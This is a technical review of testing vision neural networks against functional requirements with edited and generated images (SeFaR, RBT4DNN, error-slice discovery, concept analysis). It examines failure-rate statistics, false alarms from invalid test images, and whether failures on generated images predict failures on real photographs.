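Mozumder and colleagues report that an average of 16.3% of the tests across their experiments revealed a weakness. This average leaves out most of the cases in which the networks did well. The researchers began with 12 pairings of a requirement and a feature tree, such as S1 with the background. In six of them, edits at the root of the tree caused no failures. They excluded five of these and kept the sixth, Martian weather, but tested its specific features instead of the root.

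If the 16.3% average weights the seven remaining pairings equally, including the five excluded pairings as zeros would reduce it to 16.3 × 7 / 12 = 9.5%. If it weights each image equally, it would fall less, because each excluded pairing adds only 1,000 images. With 35,000 images in the remaining pairings, for example, the average would fall to 14.3%.

SeFaR spends most of its tests on branches where the network has already failed, which also raises the average. Edits to the whole background, most of which led to failure under three of the driving requirements, presumably raise it too. The 16.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary change of scenery would make a network fail. The rates for individual features are more useful because each applies to a particular change to a known set of seed images.

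### Why 1,000 edits are worth fewer than 1,000 tests

If the 1,000 images behind a failure rate were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the failure rate and n the number of images. For green vehicles, p is 0.397 and n is 1,000, which gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points. But the 1,000 images show only 100 scenes, each edited ten times. If the network accelerates towards a green car on a particular street, it will probably do the same when the editing model paints the car a slightly different green.

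Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. Their usual correction is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of edits per seed image. The correlation ρ ("rho") measures how alike the results within a scene are. At 0, one edit's result says nothing about the others. At 1, all ten edits of a scene pass or all ten fail.

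Mozumder and colleagues do not report the correlation. If it is 0.5, the 1,000 images are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182 independent tests, and the margin for green vehicles grows to 7.1 points, which puts the failure rate between about 33% and 47%. Even with a correlation of 1, the margin would be 9.6 points.

In the experiments with DILLEMA, the caption-rewriting method, errors were concentrated in certain seed images. A rough fit to those results gives a correlation of nearly 0.6. Those experiments used different networks and a different kind of edit, so 0.5 is a reasonable assumption here.

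Even with the wider margins, green is clearly worse than blue, but blue (11.3%) and trucks (10.5%) are too close to rank. The 2.4% for dust storms is 24 images, which could come from as few as three Martian scenes. Someone should look at those scenes before drawing conclusions about dust in general.

The correction also affects features that caused no failures. When n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests. If the ten edits of each scene always gave the same result, the 1,000 tests would count as only 100, and the limit would be 3%. SeFaR stops exploring a branch when its tests produce no failures, so it could abandon a feature that makes the network fail in 2% of scenes.

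Using more seed images solves much of the problem without requiring more edits. At the same correlation, 1,000 edits made from 500 seed images, two per image, give as much information as 667 independent tests. The margin for green vehicles would be 3.7 points instead of 7.1. For the driving network, the extra seed images would be easy to get because a fine-tuned generator already produces them. A tester who has only 100 suitable photographs can still report an accurate margin by repeatedly drawing 100 scenes at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the failure rate each time.

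### Do two changes together do more harm?

Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify a network's weaknesses. Their clearest example is S5, where new lighting caused failures on 29.1% of the images, a traffic-light pole on 26.7%, and both together on 51.3%. But two unrelated changes would also cause more failures together than either does alone, because each gives the network another chance to fail.

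If the two changes acted independently, an image would pass only if it survived both. The expected failure rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.291) × (1 − 0.267) = 0.480, or 48.0%.

The measured rate is only 3.3 points higher. Even if all the images were independent tests, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.2 points, so these figures don't show that either change makes the other more harmful.

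They don't rule it out either, because some scenes may be more fragile than others. Suppose half of the scenes never fail, while in the other half new lighting causes failures 58.2% of the time and a pole 53.4% of the time. The averages over all scenes are still 29.1% and 26.7%. If the two changes act independently, together they would cause failures 1 − 0.418 × 0.466 = 80.5% of the time in the fragile half. That is 40.3% over all scenes, so 51.3% would be a real amplification.

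To find out which is the case, the tester can calculate this separately for each seed image and average the results. SeFaR already makes ten edits per scene for each change, so this requires no new images. Readers can't run the same check for the sky and the building from the published figures, because the paper gives only their combined rate of 40.8%.

Green trucks show the opposite pattern. If the colour and the type acted independently, they would cause failures on 1 − (1 − 0.397) × (1 − 0.105) = 46.0% of the images. The measured rate was 25.5%, which is lower than the 39.7% for green vehicles of any type. This gap of 14.2 points is larger than its margin of error, which is about 9.5 points with a within-scene correlation of 0.5.

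Green paint seems to do less harm on a truck than on a sedan. A truck fills more of the picture, so the image may contain other evidence that something is ahead. Or the editing model may paint only the cab green and leave the trailer white. The tester could check the second explanation by looking at the images, and test the first by asking for a green bus, which is also large but would be green all over.

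Single-feature failures therefore don't reliably predict which combinations will cause failures. Arif and colleagues test image corruptions singly and in pairs before predicting the effect of larger mixtures, and the green truck is a good reason to include the pairs. SeFaR tests a combination only if its parts have already caused failures, so it would miss two changes that cause failures only together, such as a grey vehicle in front of a grey building.

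### Grouping errors in existing images

A developer with a large collection of labelled photographs can look for concepts that cause failures without generating any images. An error slice is a group of images that share a describable property and have an unusually high error rate. The simplest method of finding one compares the model's error rate on each group with its overall error rate and reports the group if the difference exceeds a threshold.

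A high error rate in a group is weak evidence by itself. The group may be small, or a VLM may have put the wrong images in it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, check instead whether errors become more frequent as images fit the description better. A language model first suggests possible problems, such as "bicycle at night", and captions of images from the dataset supply others. A VLM then answers yes or no for each object in the photographs. Its internal scores for the two words give the strength of the match:

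c = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

A value near 1 means the object fits the description well. The method takes only the objects with a value above 0.5, sorts them by c, and fits a straight line to the errors in each successive stretch of the list. For example, if the error rate rises from 20% where c is 0.6 to 50% where c is 0.9, the slope is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. The method accepts a description if the steepest slope is above 0.2.

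This test accepted dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that won't close as real causes of difficulty for object detectors. It rejected very distant cars, for which the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few cars hidden behind trees to reach a conclusion.

To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset from more than 12,000 images. Experts defined the error slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. Of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked as the best fit for each slice, an average of 73% belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which combines simple tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded". HiBug2 also proposed 3,666 slices, compared with 102 for GH-ESD, so a developer would have far more to read. However, the researchers had replaced all the detectors' errors outside the defined slices with correct answers. In ordinary data, those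 errors would remain and make the slices harder to find.

The check for a trend contributed only a small part of the improvement. It raised F1, a combined score for finding the real slices and avoiding false ones, by an average of 3.7% over a plain threshold. Taking the steepest of many slopes also makes chance results more likely, since a stretch can contain as few as five objects. The researchers tried a stricter version that requires a strong, statistically significant correlation, and it did about as well, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77.

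Retraining gave better evidence that a slice was useful. The researchers found that detectors often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person, so they gave such images more weight in training. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

For the vehicle-in-front rule, the number of suitable images would be the limiting factor. If a dataset has 300 images with a vehicle close ahead and 2% of those vehicles are green, the failure rate for green vehicles has to be estimated from six images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's coverage limits any method of this kind. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which looks for errors in image generators, adds that a fixed dataset makes it hard to isolate the exact cause of a failure. If all six green vehicles were photographed at dusk, no statistical test could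 separate the effect of the color from that of the light. SeFaR can avoid this problem by making the same car green in an image set at noon.

One advantage of existing images is that an editing model can't have caused the vision model's errors on them. They can also provide candidate features for SeFaR. If a group of real photographs suggests that dusk is a problem, a tester can add dusk to the feature tree and measure its effect with edits.

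### Searching for whatever changes the output

SeFaR starts with features that people have named and tests whether they matter. A counterfactual method can instead look for any small change that affects the network and name it afterwards. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, do this with a tool called Detect, which uses StyleGAN, a generator that controls each image through thousands of numbers called channels. Some channels affect overall properties such as pose and shape, and others affect details such as texture and lighting.

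Detect estimates how much each channel influences the network's score for the correct label. One way to do this is to change the channel slightly and measure the result:

sensitivity = (new score − old score) / size of the change

The method keeps the most influential channels, makes a visible change to each in turn, and records those that shift the score by more than a set threshold. A vision-language model (VLM) then classifies each change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a network that detects glasses, removing the glasses should change the answer, but changing the eyebrows should not. In one example, Chen and colleagues found that changes to facial expression and sunlight lowered the network's confidence and sometimes made it miss glasses that were still there.

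The method could reveal a weakness that no expert or language model would list. It also counts a large drop in confidence as a failure even if the label stays correct, so it can give an early warning. Such a drop does not violate a functional requirement.

A channel may control more than one property. The channels used by Detect score 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that every channel controls only one. If a channel changes both the colour of a car and the brightness of the road, the tester still has to separate the two effects. Detect also needs a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of images as the network under test. Training one for road scenes would probably require much more data and computation than running an existing editing model. A team could use Detect once to find unexpected features and then test each with SeFaR's edits.

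### Reading the network's internal features

All of these methods judge a network by its output, but a VLM can also help interpret the network's internal representations. Mavridou and colleagues propose this as part of SemaLens, the companion to their requirements tool. When a network labels an image as a truck, SemaLens would check whether the network's internal representation of the image also contains concepts such as "metallic" and "rectangular". If it doesn't, the network may have reached the right label for the wrong reason.

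Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried the idea on ResNet18, trained to sort photographs into ten categories. They divided the network into an encoder, which turns the image into 512 numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a label. They then fitted a formula that translates the encoder's numbers into those of CLIP:

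r(z) = Mz + d

Here z is the encoder's output for an image. The researchers chose the table M and the list d to make r(z) as close as possible to CLIP's numbers for the same image. Because CLIP represents text in the same way, they could check whether r(z) was closer to "metallic" or to "ears". For a photograph of a truck, it should be closer to "metallic".

They made this comparison for every pair of 18 concepts and recorded how often each result occurred in a set of images. The results form a grid called a semantic heatmap. Subtracting the grid for correctly labelled trucks from the grid for mislabelled ones shows which concepts differ most between the two groups.

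The translation can also suggest where a fault lies. If CLIP labels an image correctly from its own numbers but incorrectly from r(z), the encoder has probably lost something important. If CLIP gets the right label from both, the encoder kept the information and the head probably misused it. Hu and colleagues attributed about 40% of the ordinary errors to the encoder and 60% to the head. For images with tiny pixel changes designed to fool the network, they attributed 90% of the errors to the encoder.

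For the driving network, the same test could compare "a vehicle close ahead" with "an empty road". If r(z) for a green truck is closer to "an empty road", the encoder has failed to represent the truck, and training it on more green vehicles might help. If r(z) is closer to "a vehicle close ahead", the developer should look at the layers that calculate the acceleration. But the test works only if CLIP can distinguish the two scenes, and VLMs are poor at judging distance.

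A heatmap also shows only which concepts accompany the errors, so it has the same weakness as SeFaR's 69%. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to methods that use a separate language model to explain failures. That model played no part in the decision, so its explanation may be wrong or reflect its own biases. The objection applies to SeFaR's list of candidates, but much less to its failure rates, because those come from running the network under test on new images.

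CB-SLICE avoids the separate model by working with concept bottleneck networks. These first estimate whether each of a list of concepts is present and then calculate the label from those estimates alone. A developer can therefore overwrite one estimate and see what happens to the label. CB-SLICE scores the influence of concept i on an image as

T = (1 − c) × D(y₀, y) + c × D(y₁, y),

where c is the network's estimate of the probability that the concept is present, and y is its original set of label probabilities. The sets y₀ and y₁ result from fixing the concept as absent or present, and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far each differs from y. CB-SLICE then groups the errors according to the most influential concepts.

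A concept bottleneck network links each concept directly to the output, but it has to be built that way from the start and trained with labels for every concept. The driving network in the SeFaR tests computes steering and acceleration directly from the image. Even in a concept bottleneck network, the score might show that the car accelerated because the estimate for "vehicle close ahead" was too low, but a tester would still need edited images to find out that green paint had lowered the estimate.

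Developers can also intervene inside an ordinary network. *X-SYS* (2026) describes SemanticLens, a tool that lets a user search a vision model's internal components with a phrase and suppress or amplify the matches. If a search for "green" found a component in the driving network, a developer could suppress it and run the green-vehicle images again. If the car stopped accelerating, the component would be part of the cause. The developer would also have to rerun the images with green traffic lights, since the network may need the same component to recognise them.

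## Telling a model failure from a faulty test image

A network that accelerates towards a green truck in a generated image has broken the vehicle-in-front rule only if the truck really is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane. Before blaming the network or the paint, a developer has four things to check:

1. Does the precondition still hold? If the truck appears to be 12 meters away, the rule does not apply and the failure is a false alarm.
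2. Did only the intended feature change? If the editing model also darkened the road, the network has still broken the rule, but the darkness may be the cause.
3. Is the image realistic? If the truck has no wheels, the network has failed on a scene it would never meet on a road.
4. Is the expected answer still right? If the edit puts a child in the road at a green light, a network that brakes is right, even though S3 requires it to accelerate.

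The precondition comes first because an image that doesn't satisfy it needs no further checks. It is also the only one of the four that both RBT4DNN and SeFaR measure automatically.

### How many images satisfy the precondition

Precondition match is the share of generated images judged to satisfy the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues report that RBT4DNN's images average 91.9% over 19 requirements about digits, faces and driving. The driving requirements average lower, at 82.3%, and range from 65% to 97%. SeFaR's edited images average 93.4%, with 91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the NASA rover and 99.7% for Mars. SeFaR's task is easier because it starts from images that already satisfy the precondition and only has to preserve it.

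The driving figures come from the yes/no classifiers described earlier, one for each glossary term. A program combines their answers the way the precondition combines the terms. The rover figures come from similar classifiers with an average accuracy of 96.7%. Mozumder and colleagues asked MiniCPM, a VLM, whether each Mars image contained big rocks.

These judges make mistakes in both directions. If a classifier misses a feature that is in the image, the measured match is too low. This seems to have happened with S5, the rule about the leftmost lane, which had the lowest match in the RBT4DNN tests. Mozumder and colleagues looked at eight S5 images, including four that the classifiers had rejected. None showed the car in an intersection, and the lane was unclear in only one, where the road had no markings.

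A classifier that accepts a feature that isn't there makes the match look too high. If t is the true match, s the share of valid images that the classifiers accept, and f the share of invalid images that they accept, then

measured match = t × s + (1 − t) × f.

For driving, the classifiers accepted 94.8% of valid held-out images (s). The test included only images labeled as satisfying the precondition, so it didn't measure f, the share of invalid images the classifiers accept. If f is zero, a measured match of 82.3% means a true match of 0.823 / 0.948 = 86.8%. If f is 50%, the true match is (0.823 − 0.5) / (0.948 − 0.5) = 72.1%. The true match could therefore be higher or lower than the published figure.

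SeFaR's lowest match figures are for S3, which requires the car to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is close ahead. They were 84.3% after edits to the whole background, 80.5% after edits to natural features and 71.4% after edits to tree density. Mozumder and colleagues inspected some of the rejected images, saw that the road layout and surrounding objects had not changed, and concluded that the classifiers were too strict. They add that the green light is not always clearly visible even in the seed image. This is a separate problem, because if the light can't be seen there, nobody can tell whether the edit preserved it, and the network has no green light to respond to. Denser trees might also hide a light that was visible before.

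### The rule whose failures were false alarms

S3 also caused problems in the RBT4DNN tests, where the network failed to accelerate on about 11.3% of the generated images. Several of the researchers examined 30 of these failures and found that every one showed a vehicle close ahead in the same lane. S3 therefore did not apply to any of the 30 images. The vehicle-in-front rule, S1, did apply, and the network obeyed it by keeping its acceleration at zero or below.

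Mozumder and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 11.3% for this requirement. They calculate it as

false-positive rate = (1 − match among failures) × (1 − pass rate).

For S3, this gives (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.887) = 0.113. The formula divides the false alarms by all tests, including those the network passed. In a run of 1,000 images, about 113 would be false alarms.

A developer who opens the folder of 113 failures needs to know how many are real. The share of false failures, calculated as 1 − match among failures, is 100% in the sample of 30. A sample this size leaves some uncertainty, but if more than about 10% of the failures were genuine, it would probably have included at least one.

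The published false-positive rate can never exceed the failure rate, so it is small whenever the network passes most of its tests. If a network passes 95% of its tests, its false-positive rate is at most 5%, even if every failure is false. For the ImageNet requirement about insects, Mozumder and colleagues estimate a rate of 2.3%. The lowest pass rate in that experiment was 93.7%, and at that pass rate about 37% of the failures (2.3 / 6.3) would be false.

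False alarms also make up a larger share of the failures as the network improves. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images are invalid, and that the test counts a failure on 45 of them because the correct response differs from the one it expects. If the network also fails on 20% of the 950 valid images, there are 190 genuine failures, and 19% of all failures are false alarms. If a better network fails on only 2% of the valid images, there are 19 genuine failures, and 70% of all failures are false alarms. The developer then spends most of the review on false alarms, even though the images are the same.

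The S3 generator had misjudged distance. Its training images included scenes with a vehicle 16 to 25 meters ahead, which satisfy the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues suspect that it did not learn the exact distance and so sometimes drew the vehicle too close. They removed those scenes, fine-tuned the generator again and made 1,000 new images. The network failed on one of them, and that image also broke the precondition.

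The new test is cleaner, but it no longer deliberately covers the ordinary situation in which a car should pull away at a green light with another vehicle 20 meters ahead. A tester could leave a similar margin for the vehicle-in-front rule by training the generator only on vehicles within 7 meters. A vehicle drawn two meters too far away would then still be within the 10-meter limit, but the images would include few vehicles between 7 and 10 meters away.

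Invalid images can also produce passes. If the S3 generator draws a car eight meters ahead and the network accelerates towards it, the test records a pass even though the network has broken the vehicle-in-front rule. Developers should review a sample of passes as well as failures, and calculate the pass rate from valid images only. For S3, the reviewed failures suggest that this corrected rate is close to 100% rather than 88.7%.

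### How often people reject generated images

RBT4DNN reports that the authors who reviewed 300 failing images disagreed about the precondition on only 1.7% of them. Other researchers have asked outsiders to judge test images, usually for simpler tasks than driving.

In an early study, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) recruited 220 people online to judge images from five test generators, all older than today's diffusion-based editors. Two people looked at each image and either chose the class it showed or answered that it did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people recognise it as, say, a house number, and label-preserving if they still see the original digit.

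A generated image can be valid but no longer match its original label. For photographs of house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. A generator called Sinvad started from images of fives. People accepted 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a five, and most showed a different digit.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct the training images, and rejects a test image that it reconstructs poorly. Their decisions matched human judgments on 78% of the images. They cannot detect a changed label, because a clear picture of a 1 is an ordinary house number. The same problem would arise with S3, since a road with a car close ahead is an ordinary road scene.

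Maryam and colleagues used a similar procedure with 364 people. The table shows their results for the diffusion model with the larger of two step sizes. The last column gives the share of misclassified images that were valid and still had the right label. Only these images are useful to a developer.

| Subject | Misclassified images | Valid | Valid, with the label kept | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
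| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Nearly all the teddy bear images were valid, but people no longer saw a teddy bear in almost half of the valid ones. A tester who checked only whether the images looked like real objects would have missed this.

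These results are probably worse than a tester should expect from SeFaR. The generators in both studies kept altering an image until the classifier changed its answer, which can happen because the alterations have turned a 5 into a 6. SeFaR requests a fixed number of edits and does not steer each image towards a failure. Faulty images can still collect among the failures, as they did for S3. Baresi and colleagues report that, according to human judges, more than 99% of DILLEMA's ImageNet images kept their original labels. But that percentage is for all the images, and the share of faulty images among the failures could be higher, so a check of random images cannot replace a check of the failures.

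Newer studies add ways to record doubt. The assessors in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) can answer "unsure" when asked whether an image keeps its label, and the share of unsure answers becomes an ambiguity score. They also rate realism from 0 to 1, because a cartoon of a truck may be easy to recognise and still be a poor test. The study measures agreement between assessors with Fleiss' kappa:

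κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is how often the assessors agree, and C is how often they would agree by chance. If two people each accept 90% of images at random, they agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 91% of images, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When most images are valid, high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the assessors are looking carefully.

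*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) aims to reduce the number of images that people have to check. It uses active learning, in which a program selects the images whose labels are likely to improve it most, people label those, and the program classifies the rest. The study tests the method on a public dataset and an industrial one. Two people outside the author team labelled the industrial images, so those labels are more independent than the ones in the RBT4DNN review.

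### Three explanations for the background failures

SeFaR's most dramatic results came from changing the whole background. The table lists the driving requirements, the network's pass rate for each after these edits, and the kind of output that counts as a failure.

| Requirement | Pass rate | Output that fails |
|---|---|---|
| S1, vehicle close ahead | 100% | Accelerating |
| S2, red or yellow light | 100% | Not slowing down |
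| S3, green light and clear road | 36.3% | Not accelerating |
| S4, rightmost lane | 100% | Steering right |
| S5, leftmost lane | 9.7% | Steering left |
| S6, vehicle close on the left | 14.4% | Steering left |
| S7, vehicle close on the right | 100% | Steering right |

Mozumder and colleagues consider two explanations for the low pass rates. Either the edits broke the preconditions, or the network is not robust to background changes. They reject the first because the precondition match was around 90% in these cases and the images they inspected still satisfied the precondition.

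The counts suggest that faulty images don't explain most of the failures. For S3, the network failed on 637 of 1,000 images, and the classifiers rejected 157 of the 1,000 for not matching the precondition. Even if the network failed on all 157, they would account for only 25% of its failures. The other 480 failures would be on the 843 images the classifiers accepted, a failure rate of 57%. Invalid images could explain all the failures only if the classifiers were wrong about more than half of the images they accepted. For S5 and S6, about 90% of the images matched the precondition, so the roughly 100 invalid ones could explain at most 12% of the failures.

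A third possibility is that a photorealistic background is unfamiliar to the network, whatever it shows, because the network learned to drive from images made by the CARLA simulator. The SeFaR paper calls the driving data "real-world" in its introduction, but its evaluation describes a simulated car in one of CARLA's towns. The seed images came from generators fine-tuned on the CARLA images, so each driving test is an edited imitation of a simulated scene. The editing model can produce photorealistic pictures, and when it replaces the whole background it may also replace the simulator's style.

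The pattern in the table fits this explanation. If the network responded to any unfamiliar picture by slowing a little and steering slightly left, it would pass S1, S2, S4 and S7 every time and fail S3, S5 and S6, whatever was in the new background. The measured results are similar, except that the network still passed some of the tests for S3, S5 and S6. The leftward shift could be well below the network's typical steering error and still cause failures on S5 or S6, because their predicates change from pass to fail at zero.

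If this is what happened, the perfect scores for S1 and S2 are less impressive than they seem, because the network would be passing by slowing down for anything strange, not because it still notices the vehicle or the red light. The drift is an inference from the pass rates, but a tester could check it without generating new images by recording the steering and acceleration for the background edits under all seven requirements and comparing them with the values on the seed images. If the values shift in the same direction under every requirement, the cause is probably something all the edits share.

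Other results suggest that the simulator is not the whole explanation. The network's developers started from a model trained on ImageNet photographs, so photographs were not entirely new to it. The rover's detector, which was trained on photographs, also failed after some background edits, although its seed images were generated too. Adding a traffic-light pole, which changes only a small part of the picture, caused failures under S5. On the other hand, the Mars network, which was trained on real photographs and tested with edited versions of real images, never failed after general edits to the weather or the ground.

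The two remaining explanations would require different fixes. If new backgrounds cause the failures, the network needs more varied training scenes, which the simulator could supply. If photorealism causes them, the network needs training on photographs or photorealistic images, and more simulated towns might not help.

### An edit that changes nothing

A tester can use a control to separate the effect of the requested change from the effect of editing itself. The tester sends each seed image to the editing model with an instruction to change nothing, then runs the network on the result. Suppose the network fails S3 on 40% of these images and on 64% of those with a new background. At most 24 percentage points of the failure rate could then be due to the content of the new background. The SeFaR results do not include this baseline.

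An editing model told to "change nothing" may return an almost exact copy, which would make editing look more harmless than it is. A better control is to request a replacement that matches the original. For the vehicle-in-front rule, the tester could ask the editor to replace a black sedan with another black sedan in the same place. The editor has to redraw the car, as it would when changing the car's color to green. For a background, the tester could ask for the same street, with the same buildings and light.

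If the network passes on a redrawn street but fails on a new one, the new street may be difficult because of what it contains or because it looks more like a photograph. To find out which is likelier, the tester can render the same traffic in a different CARLA town, which changes the background but keeps the simulator's style. If the network passes there too, style is the likelier cause.

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* uses another kind of control, which changes the network instead of the edits. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to vary features of skin images, such as pigmentation, and measured how much each change raised a classifier's melanoma score. They then ran the same test on 18 classifiers trained with randomly shuffled labels, which carried no information about melanoma.

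The shuffled classifiers also produced statistically significant responses to the edits, so a tester who relied on significance alone would have concluded that they used medical features too. The size of the response was more informative. After Rahman and colleagues adjusted for differences in score scale, real melanoma classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones.

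A driving network trained on shuffled steering and acceleration values could serve the same purpose. It would output roughly the average value for every image and pass or fail according to the sign of that average, so its pass rate would mean little. The tester would instead compare how much each edit changes this network's output with how much the same edit changes the real network's output.

The melanoma study also measured unintended changes. When Rahman and colleagues increased pigmentation, their evaluator's score for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, while its score for a blue-whitish veil rose by 7.2. They therefore attribute an effect to the whole edit, not only to the feature it is named after.

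SeFaR could easily miss a side effect like this because it asks its VLM only about the feature being edited. When it edits a vehicle's colour, the VLM reports new colours and isn't prompted to mention a new shadow. A tester could run the classifiers for all the glossary terms on both images and list every answer that changes. If a colour edit often turns "within 10 meters" from yes to no, the editor is also moving or resizing the vehicle. The glossary doesn't cover everything, so someone should still compare some image pairs by eye.

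### Judges that share the editor's mistakes

An automatic judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model that produced the image. Suppose an editing model spoils the precondition in 100 of 1,000 images, and each of two judges misses 20% of the spoiled ones. About 4 spoiled images get past both judges if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 do if they always miss the same images, in which case the second judge adds nothing.

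SeFaR's editing model and the VLM that describes its changes both come from the Qwen family. If both were trained on similar pictures and captions, they may have the same blind spots. For example, the editor might draw a truck at the wrong size for its distance, and the VLM might describe the scene as if only the type of vehicle had changed. The match figures are less exposed to this problem than the descriptions are, because Mozumder and colleagues checked the precondition with models from outside the family (the separate classifiers and MiniCPM).

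Shared training labels can cause the same problem even when the models are unrelated. RBT4DNN's generators and classifiers learned from images with the same glossary labels. If those labels mark straight hair as wavy, the generator may draw straight hair for a wavy-hair requirement, and the classifier may accept it as wavy.

Rahman and colleagues faced this problem when they trained classifiers to detect one known feature each, to see whether their test would identify it. The test succeeded for all 16 classifiers. But the same model had supplied the labels for these classifiers and for the generator's training images, so the result could have reflected a shared error. They repeated the test with labels from a second model, and it succeeded for all 12 new classifiers, which covered three of the four features. The fourth had only 37 suitable pairs of training images, below the minimum of 50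 they had set in advance. The second model was not fully independent of the first, because both had learned from the same expert-labelled images.

For the vehicle-in-front rule, a developer could use a VLM from another family to look for side effects and a depth-estimation network to check the distance. A person should still review a sample of the failures. Thirty images are enough to reveal a problem as large as the one in S3, but to show that false alarms make up less than 1% of the failures, the reviewer would need to check about 300 and find no false alarms.

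### When the right answer is open to dispute

An image can satisfy the precondition, look realistic and still have no single correct answer. For example, looking more closely at a picture of a moth on a daisy will not settle whether "daisy" is a wrong answer.

Running more than one network on the same images helps. In the failures that all three ImageNet classifiers shared, the most frequent wrong answers were flowers, which suggests a problem with the image or the requirement. Other mistakes came from only one classifier, which often answered "tick". That answer is wrong under the requirement because ticks have eight legs and are not insects. Mozumder and colleagues show one of these images and note that the animal is clearly not a tick. A failure that only one network makes is more likely to be that network's fault. It is less certain that a shared failure comes from the image or the requirement,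 since all three classifiers were trained on ImageNet and could share a real weakness.

Reviewers therefore need a third category, "disputed", besides "genuine failure" and "false alarm". If they sort 100 failures into 60 genuine, 25 false and 15 disputed, the developer can report between 60 and 75 genuine failures and publish the disputed images. The developer then has to decide which answers are acceptable for a disputed image and write that into the requirement. For the insects, the precondition could exclude prominent flowers, or the postcondition could accept the name of any object that takes up a large part of the picture.

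## Whether failures on generated images predict failures on real ones

When an editing model painted the vehicle ahead green, the driving network broke the vehicle-in-front rule on 39.7% of the images. A developer who wants to put such a network in a car needs to know whether it would also fail more often behind real green vehicles, and by how much. The quantity of interest is

D = failure rate on photographs with the feature − failure rate on matched photographs without it.

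"Matched" means the distance, road and light are the same and only the paint differs. The 39.7% figure estimates the first rate, but for edited images. The second rate is zero in the SeFaR tests because they started from images the network had passed, but it would probably be higher on unselected photographs.

Mozumder and colleagues did not compare SeFaR's failure rates with failure rates on photographs of the same features. They could not do so for Martian dust because their Mars dataset contains no dust storms. RBT4DNN's realism scores compare the images, not how often a network fails on them. The evidence on whether failures on generated images predict failures on real ones therefore comes from related work, mostly on image classifiers and on segmentation networks, which label every pixel.

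### What it means for the results to agree

Generated tests can rank features correctly by failure rate and still get the rates wrong. Suppose the driving network fails on 12% of photographs of green vehicles, 4% of blue ones and 3% of trucks. That is the same order as in SeFaR's tests, so the developer was right to start by collecting more photographs of green vehicles. But anyone who expected a 40% failure rate on green vehicles overestimated it by a factor of more than three.

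Developers also use tests to choose between networks. Generated images are good enough for this if the network that does better on them also does better on photographs, even if every failure rate differs from the rate on photographs.

Matching failure rates are the strictest form of agreement between results on generated and real images. If the rates match for every feature and every network, the rankings of features and networks by failure rate must match too, but those rankings can match even when the rates are very different.

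### Ranking networks on generated weather

The most direct evidence compares how networks rank on generated and real images. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, a set of European street photographs. They generated street scenes in fog, rain, snow, at night and in India, without using any photographs of those conditions. They scored each network on these scenes and on real photographs, from ACDC for the weather and night scenes and from IDD for India.

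For each category, such as "road", the score divides the number of pixels that the network and the correct labels both call road by the number that either calls road. The researchers averaged this over all categories and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

r = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here gᵢ and pᵢ are the scores of network i on generated images and on photographs, and ḡ and p̄ are their averages. The table gives the correlations for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion (1.5 and the larger XL) and for two older methods.

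| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 (GAN) |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 (GAN) |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 (GAN) |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 (physical simulation) |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | – |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen networks rank in the same order on generated and real images with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. For a correlation of 0.85, that is about 82%.

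Networks that do well on ordinary photographs tend to do well on difficult ones, so some correlation would appear even if the generated weather were useless. Loiseau and colleagues checked for this by using ordinary Cityscapes photographs as the predictor. At night, the generated images had more than twice the correlation of the ordinary ones, which puts the ordinary ones at about 0.42 or less and their chance of a correct order at about 64%. But for fog, ordinary photographs reached 0.78, so images from the smaller generator (0.77) added nothing.

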